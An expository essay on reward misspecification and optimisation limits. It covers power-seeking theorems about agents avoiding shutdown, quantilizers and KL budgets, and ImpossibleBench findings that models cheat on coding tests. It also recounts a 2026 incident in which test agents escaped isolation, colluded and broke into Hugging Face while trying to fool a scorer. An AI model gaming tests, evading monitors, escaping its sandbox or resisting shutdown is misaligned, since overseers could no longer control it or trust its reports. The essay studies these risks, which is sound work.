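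A test with finitely many samples could easily miss the spike. If the world is a line of length 1 and the spike is 0.0004 wide, there is about a 67 percent chance that 1,000 uniformly random samples all miss it. In more dimensions, the spike doesn't have to be narrow. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball with a radius of 0.05 spans a tenth of the cube in each direction but fills only about one part in 4 trillion of its volume.

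### How likely is such a proxy?

Cross and colleagues call their construction "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating the danger would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. They suggest one that favours simple functions, because there is evidence that machine learning favours them too. But the probability of any particular function then depends heavily on the language used to measure simplicity, and nobody has established which language matches a real training process.

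Some ordinary errors can also do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, something useful only as a means to the real one. Suppose the real goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent can reach it only once every 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every step spent at the instrumental goal, an agent that maximises average proxy reward will stay there for ever. This error is much easier to imagine than a spike at the worst state, since people often praise progress towards a goal as if it were valuable in itself. The result is milder than the spike's, though, because the agent merely fails to deliver the real goal.

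Another natural error is to give attributes the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently from how people do. Such a proxy can't reach its maximum at a state if another feasible state has more of one attribute and no less of any other. Its maximum must therefore lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states where more of one attribute requires less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a bounded world, maximising some proxy of this kind drives human value to a given level or below exactly when the frontier contains a state that bad.

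The example of happiness and beauty shows that mentioning every attribute may help little. The proxy x + 0.05y is still highest at 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Near that state, the agent would have to give up about 1/19 of a unit of happiness for each unit of beauty, so any weight on beauty below 1/19 has the same effect as omitting it. Mentioning both attributes still provides some protection, because full optimisation can't leave the total below 4.25, whereas the worst attainable state has a total of 0.

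### Agents that keep their options open

The results so far start from what people want and show how a proxy for it can go wrong. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what the best policies for different reward functions have in common, without reference to human wishes. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent knows how its actions change them.

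In a small example, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it is switched off for ever. If it goes right, it enters a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it can stay in any of them permanently. Suppose each state has a different reward and the agent maximises its average reward in the long run. It will head for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward.

Across all possible arrangements of the same rewards among the four states, the off state has the highest reward in a quarter of them, so going right is optimal in the other three quarters. With 999 rooms instead of three, going right would be optimal in 99.9 percent of arrangements. An agent that chooses left or right by tossing a coin ends up switched off half the time, however many rooms there are.

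The general proof pairs up reward functions. If a reward function makes being switched off optimal, swapping the off state's reward with that of a room makes going right optimal instead. Every reward function that favours the off state therefore has its own partner that favours a room, so those favouring the off state can never be a majority. Turner and colleagues extend this argument to random environments and larger sets of possible final patterns of behaviour. They conclude that, for agents that maximise long-run average reward, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown whenever the agent has several other places to end up.

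They define a state's power as the average, over reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there, excluding the state's own reward. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, because the best of the three rooms has an expected reward of 3/4.

The contrast with the random agent depends on the layout. If four doors led directly to the off state and the three rooms, a random agent would avoid the off state three times in four, as often as the optimal agent does across the rearranged rewards. At the fork, all three rooms lie behind one choice, and only an agent that looks ahead takes them into account. An optimal agent that cares only about the next step compares the off state with the corridor and goes left in half of the arrangements.

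Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument beyond optimal agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect it to different outcomes. Under their conditions, most parameter settings lead such a procedure to the larger set of outcomes. The result covers any procedure whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. This would include an agent that picks the final state with the lowest reward, since the off state has the lowest reward of the four in only a quarter of the arrangements.

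An agent can therefore avoid shutdown for most objectives without being good at maximising any of them, as long as its objective determines which outcome it brings about. An agent that chooses randomly between left and right doesn't meet this condition, because changing its objective has no effect on the choice.

### From power to harm

Power-seeking in this sense can be harmless, and can even make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues suggest that most reward functions would make a robot avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

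The word "most" is based on counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues accept this point and reply that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to specify. The count also depends on how the model divides up the world, so a distinction that matters to nobody can change the result, as with the coin flips in the log. If the agent at the fork could choose among ten distinct ways of being switched off, each with its own reward, going left would be optimal in ten of every 13 arrangements.

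Two philosophers have questioned how much follows from theorems of this kind. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that rational agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more options later. He concludes that this at best weakly supports the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, argues that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity.

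It is also uncertain whether results about optimal agents apply to trained ones. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. A system that has only learned habits that earned reward during training may not be optimising that reward.

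### Possible harm, average harm and harm under most objectives

These theorems are hard to rank by strength, because each covers a different set of objectives and reaches a different conclusion about them:

| Result | Objectives covered | Conclusion about a strong optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Cross and colleagues | At least one proxy that passes the test | Human value falls to its minimum |
| Marklund and colleagues, March 2026 | The average over proxies from a design process | True reward is below the threshold if the proxy carries too little information |
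| Turner and colleagues | At least half of the decisive rearrangements of any reward function | The agent tends to keep more final outcomes available |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Every proxy that omits an attribute | Utility falls below any chosen level if the attribute's floor is low enough |

Cross and colleagues show only that harm can happen. Their result is mainly useful for rebutting the claim that a strict enough test would rule out that harm.

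The March theorem of Marklund and colleagues is the only one of the four about average performance, which is closer to what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to deploy an agent. To define that average, it assumes a probability distribution over the designer's preferences. The result of Turner and colleagues holds for most objectives without such a distribution, but it is about the agent's options, and showing harm to people requires a further argument.

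Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every proxy in its class, and its conclusion is about harm itself. The class excludes proxies that mention every attribute, however badly they weight them, and the size of the harm depends on a floor that the theorem doesn't determine. Of the four warnings, theirs applies most directly when a developer knows that a proxy leaves out something important and that the agent could use it up to raise the proxy's value.

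## How much optimisation is safe

The warnings so far mostly concern an agent that maximises its proxy, but a developer can choose to apply less optimisation pressure. If a useful level of pressure exists, it lies between none, which achieves little, and unlimited pressure, which may be catastrophic.

### Goldilocks' Law

The third theorem of the March 2026 paper, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, shows that such a setting exists. It starts from the best uninformed policies, the ones that achieve contemporary value V₀, and gives each an equal probability. The agent then shifts probability towards the policies that its proxy favours, but pays a penalty for moving away from where it started. It chooses the distribution P that maximises

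λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is the starting distribution, D is the KL divergence and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays with P₀.

The theorem holds for any positive budget of information about the true reward. If there is some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value, then some proxy within the budget, combined with some λ above zero, gives the agent an expected true reward above V₀. The safety threshold is never higher than V₀, so this agent is useful and, on average, safe.

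The proof begins by solving for P, which has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann optimiser described earlier:

P(π) = P₀(π)e^{λf(π)} / Z.

Here f(π) is the expected proxy reward of policy π, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one policy scores 1 point more than another, each unit of λ multiplies the odds in its favour by e, or about 2.7. When λ is tiny, each policy gains or loses probability in proportion to how far it scores above or below the average. The initial rate of change in expected true reward is therefore the covariance between proxy and true reward among the starting policies.

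The proof then uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise. The noise adds nothing to the covariance on average, so the initial rate of improvement is η times the variance in true value among the starting policies. A small enough positive η satisfies any information budget, and the rate stays positive as long as the starting policies differ in true value. If they are all equally good, shifting probability between them can't help.

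In the earlier example of a million states with one hidden disaster, the proxy was right about all the other states. Half of them were worth 0.9 and half 0.5, so the variance is 0.04. Raising the pressure from 0 to 1 should therefore add about 0.04 to the average value, and it does, from 0.70 to 0.74. If the two values had been 0.71 and 0.69, the initial gain would have been 400 times smaller.

### A safe amount exists, but where is it?

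The theorem does not establish how large λ can be, or how much the agent gains before its performance falls. The proof uses only the slope at zero, which contains almost no information about rare disasters. In the example, the disaster changes the slope by about 0.0000002.

Even a developer who found the peak might not like the risk of disaster there. The average value in the example peaks at a pressure of about 27, where the chance of the disaster has risen from one in a million to about one in 32,000. This increase barely affects the average because the other states have improved so much.

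In the theorem, the designer also gets to choose the proxy. But an existing proxy might be negatively correlated with true value among the starting policies, and then even slight optimisation pressure lowers true value. This would happen on the energy grid if the ordinary policies with the fewest recorded outages mostly had looser safety thresholds.

The starting set matters too. The exponential formula multiplies starting probabilities, so a policy that starts at zero stays there, whatever λ is. If doing nothing is the only best uninformed policy, the agent will always do nothing. The eventual catastrophe that Marklund and colleagues describe at high pressure requires a starting set that includes catastrophic policies, as it does in the symmetric case they have in mind, where all uninformed policies look equally good in advance. Their argument about the slope works for any other starting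 distribution, such as a pretrained model's behaviour, but the improvement is then relative to that distribution and may not reach V₀.

### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a design with an explicit limit on harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead needs a base distribution over actions, such as the trading plans that human traders would come up with. It ranks these by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the best 1 percent when q = 0.01.

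The limit on harm takes two lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a),

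where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability for a. The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base.

If one in a million of the traders' plans would cause a crash, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. With q = 10⁻⁶ the limit is 1, so it gives no assurance of safety. The limit describes the worst case, where every dangerous plan is among the top scorers. If the proxy scores the dangerous plans too low for any to be in that group, the actual risk is zero.

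The quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation pressure, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 19.9 bits for q = 10⁻⁶. Each extra bit doubles the upper bound on expected harm.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of any agent with the same worst-case guarantee on harm, a result that Carey (2019) restates and extends in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose the designer knows only that the base distribution's expected harm is below some level. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the agent has multiplied by the largest factor, so the guarantee depends on that factor. Among agents that keep the factor to at most 1/q, the quantilizer does best because it puts as much probability as it can on the highest-scoring actions.

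### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of the base's harm, so it is worthless if the base is dangerous. If the base has a 5 percent risk of disaster, the guarantee at q = 0.05 allows disaster to be certain. If "harm" means a loss relative to Marklund and colleagues' baseline value, whether a base is harmless depends on the environment. It is also hard to show that a base is safe enough. To be 95 percent confident that its risk is below one in a million, a developer would need to see about three million independent trials without a disaster.

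Repeated decisions greatly weaken the limit. In the earlier example, a catastrophe requires ten exact steps with 20 options at each, so random behaviour has about a one in 10 trillion chance of causing it. A quantilizer that ranks whole ten-step plans with q = 0.05 raises this to at most 2 in a trillion. A quantilizer that ranks single steps with the same q can pick the top-scoring option every time, so it is certain to complete all ten catastrophic steps if the proxy scores them highest. Ranking whole plans avoids the problem, but an agent that works for a year would then need a base distribution over year-long plans.

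The derivation also assumed that the proxy leaves out only harms. Suppose half of the base's actions carry an unrecorded benefit of 1 and the other half an unrecorded harm of 1. These cancel out on average under the base. But if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 causes a harm of 1 every time. Carey shows that the guarantee survives in a weaker form if the unrecorded benefits have an upper limit, and disappears if neither benefits nor harms have one. If only the harms are limited, either plain imitation of the base or full optimisation has a better guarantee than anything in between.

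Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards and stay upright, but its proxy rewarded leaning forwards. In another, a car had to get over a hill to a finishing line but earned proxy reward for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted this tactic as cheating.

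The quantilizers beat the agents trained to maximise the proxy in all three tasks. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Small datasets may partly explain the weaker results. One percent of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games, which is very little for a neural network to learn from, whereas the hopping task had 3,835 recordings.

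### Best-of-n, early stopping and KL budgets

Best-of-n selection is a simpler method with a similar limit. The agent draws n candidates from the base distribution and uses the one with the highest proxy reward. It can only choose an action it has drawn, so its chance of choosing any particular action is at most n times that action's base probability. The best of 100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Its KL divergence from the base is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, assuming no ties.

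Language model developers more often limit the KL divergence, which gives much weaker protection against rare disasters. A KL limit restricts the average change in log-probability, so an agent can use all of the allowed change to make a single action far more likely. The table assumes a base risk of one in a million and a proxy that ranks the disaster highest.

| Limit on the agent | KL divergence from the base | Highest possible chance of disaster |
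|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 5.2 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL budget only | 6.6 bits | 38% |
| Best of a million | 18.5 bits | 63% |
| Quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ | 19.9 bits | 100% |

Early stopping ends training before the agent reaches the highest proxy reward it could. Marklund and colleagues interpret both early stopping and KL penalties as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. But a developer can't convert a number of training steps into a limit on how much more likely a disaster becomes. In practice, a developer would stop when an independent measure of performance stops improving. This works if the damage shows up gradually in that measure, but less well if behaviour changes abruptly as the agent becomes more capable, or if the damage is too rare to appear in the tests.

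### Measured curves

The standard experiment on this question is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied reward models, language models trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then optimised against the proxies with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. This let them track the gold score, which represents the true reward, as optimisation pressure increased.

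With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the curve they fitted is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. With natural logarithms, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is gone at d = e^(α/β). If α is three times β, for example, the peak comes at a divergence of about 55 nats, and at about 403 nats the model is no better than at the start. For any α and β, the peak comes after about 14 percent of the divergence that wipes out the gain.

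In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

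These curves resemble Goldilocks' Law, but their low points are bad answers to ordinary prompts, as scored by another model, and nothing like a catastrophe. Researchers can also locate the peak only after the fact, for a particular proxy, using a gold model that doesn't exist outside the laboratory.

### Setting the limit from the amount of data

A more recent result suggests how to choose the limit in advance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of the answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of K nats, the expected gain over the base is at most

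σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The data term comes from counting the answers the agent has information about. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the agent knows nothing about answers outside the comparisons. The best of m independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so the gain grows very slowly with the amount of data. If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons support at most 2.6 nats of useful pressure and a gain of 2.3σ. With 500 times as much data, the limits are 8.7 nats and 4.2σ. Each doubling of the data supports at most about one more bit of pressure.

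To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, only slightly more than log M (99.0 percent) but much more than √M (80.3 percent) or M (57.1 percent). The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. However, the experiment involved no human judges, and it reweighted a fixed pool of answers instead of training a new policy.

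The theory is better at explaining why gains stop than why they reverse. In its proof, the proxy is the best estimate of the true reward given the data, so expected true reward equals expected proxy reward, and more optimisation pressure can't reduce it. The base policy is also no better than chance, so an agent that fully optimises a meaningless proxy does as well as the base. In the terms of the March 2026 paper, contemporary and primordial value are equal. Excess pressure is therefore wasted but harmless in this model, whereas an agent that starts from a well-run power grid has much more to lose. This makes the formula a guide to usefulness more than to safety.

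### Errors with heavy tails

The distribution of a proxy's errors can matter more than their average size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. The normal distribution has a light tail.

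They prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policy has an expected proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base as close to zero as one likes. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces something with an enormous score. To raise the average by about 10, it can score above 1,000 once in 100 times, or above a million once in 100,000 times. The cost depends on how rare those scores were to begin with:

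| Score to exceed | New probability | KL cost if the base probability is t⁻³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks as hacks become more extreme, until it is negligible. With the light tail in the table, gaining 10 points incurs a penalty of at least about 7.6 nats.

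"Catastrophic" in the title of this work describes a milder outcome than it does for Marklund and colleagues. If true reward has a light tail, a policy so close to the base must have nearly the same expected true reward as the base. The developer sees the proxy rise sharply but gets no real improvement, which is wasteful but not disastrous. By the same calculation, if the possible losses have a heavy tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can have an enormous expected loss. In the last row of the table, an event becomes 10 trillion times as likely with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could not make any event more than 1.0003 times as likely.

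Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward, expected true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, provided true reward has no upper limit. The result depends on what a very high score implies about true reward. If true reward V and error X are independent and standard normal, an answer that scores 10 has an average true reward of 5. But if X has a much heavier tail than V, a very high score almost always comes from an ordinary answer with an extreme error.

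Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimisation is safe unless they are also independent of the true reward, which is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large, unbiased errors on mediocre ones. All the errors are light-tailed, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore drives the average true reward back to its level before selection.

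The researchers also examined two open reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence it found 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points for 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out more exploitable ones.

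If reward models have light tails, heavy tails can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw performance fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, for instance because the answers with the largest errors have features that people dislike. In that case a developer can't prevent overoptimisation just by capping the reward, even though a cap removes heavy tails. In the million-state example, the proxy never exceeds 1 but still leads to disaster. A cap can also introduce new errors. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

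### What the limit costs

A limit on optimisation applies to good results as well as bad ones. Suppose the base distribution produces some useful result with probability g and a disaster with probability h. A quantilizer can make the useful result certain only if q is at most g, and the upper bound on the chance of disaster, h/q, is then at least h/g. If the useful result occurs once in a thousand attempts and the disaster once in a billion, the bound can be as low as one in a million, which many developers would accept.

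This approach fails for results that ordinary behaviour almost never produces. If a cure for a disease is as hard to find by chance as the ten-step catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises its chance to at most one in 100 billion. Finding the cure reliably would take about 43 bits of pressure, and at that level the guarantee excludes only disasters that are much rarer than the cure. Yet such results are the main reason to want a very capable agent that pursues outcomes, since people could achieve easier ones themselves.

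A better base reduces the amount of optimisation needed. If the base consists of plans by experts who take the right step half the time, the cure turns up once in 1,024 attempts, and 10 bits are enough. But the experts' knowledge may also make ten-step disasters more likely, so the developer would have to measure the base risk again. A developer who trains a new base model on the selected outputs of the old one and then selects again would also have to remeasure it. Three rounds at q = 0.01 can make a disaster a million times as likely as it was originally, even though each round looks modest on its own.

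Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining capability limits what an AI system can achieve, and they regard reducing the risk without this sacrifice as an open problem. They suggest continuing to update the proxy during deployment as a possible solution. A better proxy would allow stronger optimisation, as more preference data does in the model of Aouad and colleagues, but only if the corrections arrive before the agent acts on the errors.

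## What experiments and incidents show about skill and error

The theorems describe what a strong optimiser would do with a flawed proxy, and the measured curves for reward models show that too much optimisation pressure makes answers worse. Neither measures how much of the harm AI systems cause in practice comes from skill. A researcher can test this by keeping the objective fixed, making the agent more capable and recording the true reward. The researcher then needs to compare the result with the harm from agents that have the right objective but make mistakes.

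### The same proxy with a more capable agent

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others used a different measure of the same consideration, and one measured traffic speed on only part of the road. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

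To vary capability, they changed the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew:

| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

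In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car about to join a busy motorway. The true reward depends on how long people's journeys take, while the proxy measures average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slightly slows the other cars. Agents with large networks stop on the slip road and never merge, so the motorway traffic, which makes up most of the average, keeps moving fast. Average speed rises, but so does average journey time, because the people in the agent's car are stuck.

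Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change of behaviour a phase transition. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of it. In the earlier example of a million states with one hidden disaster, the average outcome also looked good until optimisation pressure reached a critical level.

Network size is an imperfect measure of capability, so the researchers also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. More precise driving lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with a proxy that undervalued smooth flying, the true reward rose and then fell as training continued.

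Most of these proxies were reasonable. They correlated positively with the true reward in nearly every case, even in the behaviour of the trained agents, but hacking still occurred. The exception was average speed, which correlated negatively. Proxies with very high correlations produced no hacking, so proxy quality did matter.

The amount of harm the agents did is more debatable. In the COVID simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also counted the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see the need for them. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the cost to a patient with little money. At the prices the researchers used, $1,350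 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. A voter might prefer the larger network's COVID policy, and a richer patient might prefer its insulin policy.

The experiment also compares larger trained agents with smaller ones, whereas the claim about catastrophe concerns harm relative to deploying no agent. Without an agent, a human would presumably drive the merging car and would merge, so the agent that stops the car is probably worse than no agent. In the other environments, a larger network could do worse than a smaller one and still be better than no agent.

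Pan and colleagues then tested whether monitors could catch the bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one, usually a small or medium-sized network. They measured how often each monitor gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. The best result was 88.9 percent, but every monitor scored below 60 percent on at least one task. This kind of comparison is hard to rely on because a policy that behaves differently may be better.

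The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023; cited in the survey *AI Alignment*, 2023) measures the trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour, and compares agents trained for reward with one that acts at random. This comparison is closer to the one required to test this claim, but it has the weakness that led Marklund and colleagues to reject random behaviour as a reference point. If a game offers harmful options at every turn, a random player will choose many of them. An agent that does less harm than the random player could still do far more than one that never played.

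### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

Later experiments used language models instead of small simulations. *ImpossibleBench* takes tasks from two established coding benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. The researchers tell the model to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. A model that obeys will fail the tests, so any pass means the model cheated. As noted earlier, stronger models generally cheat more.

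The harder tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in large software projects. When the researchers added tests that contradicted the existing ones, three leading models of 2025 cheated about half the time:

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions and an option to stop and ask for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | A much smaller reduction than for the other two |
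| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

GPT-5 cheated more often, on 76 percent of tasks, when the researchers instead changed one expected result in an existing test. But it cheated on only 2.9 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short programming problems. The models had more ways to cheat in a large project, and may have been less likely to notice that the task was impossible.

More capable models do not always cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. The cheating rate also counts only successful attempts. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest, so the rate would rise with capability even if every model were equally willing to cheat. The rate is therefore a reasonable measure of the danger but a poor measure of how models' intentions change as they improve.

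On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the prompt included an instruction to stop and report any flawed test instead of working around it. With the same prompt, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time. A few sentences can remove most of a failure, even though the March 2026 theorem suggests that a safe objective may need an enormous amount of information. The models already knew a great deal about what programmers want, and the instructions only had to get them to use that knowledge. The instructions also addressed a failure that the researchers had identified in advance, and Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually patch failures of that kind.

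The direct harm here is small. A cheating model leaves the fault in the software, as an honest failure would, but it also reports that the tests have passed. If nobody checks, the fault may reach users. Automated monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on the simpler tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the harder, more realistic ones, where cheating was also more common.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

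In July 2026, impossible tasks contributed to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

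OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part.

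Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden string for any task, so stealing the answers was apparently not their main motive. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the string in the intended way. They spent days trying to learn how this scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mostly part of this effort. OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, but in both accounts the agents were trying to get a pass that they could not earn honestly.

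OpenAI's version of the scorer evaluated only the string and did not include the check they were worried about, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The incident is nevertheless strong evidence that agents can pursue an unwanted aim competently. The agents divided the work, recruited others, and achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An agent typing random commands in the same isolated environment would almost certainly never have reached Hugging Face.

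The agents also had some understanding of what they were doing. In transcripts that the investigators later read, agents recognised that Hugging Face lay outside their task and joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research. The transcripts contradict the claim, in the heading of an early Fortune account (2026), that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

The incident was expensive and alarming, but it was still far from a catastrophe as Marklund and colleagues define the term, because it destroyed only a tiny fraction of what people would have had without the agents. The Record reported that Hugging Face initially found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI says that the related intrusion into its own systems did not affect customer data. A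 Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a darker conclusion. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that might be the last. She was judging what the agents were able and willing to do and how quickly agents are improving, so her view is compatible with a low estimate of the damage. The definition of catastrophe also averages over everything that might have happened, so one mild outcome is little evidence about whether deploying such agents would be catastrophic.

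The evidence about motives has limits. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it mostly to one week, and the researchers spent only six days on its premises. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called this analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, had also taken part in the attack. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

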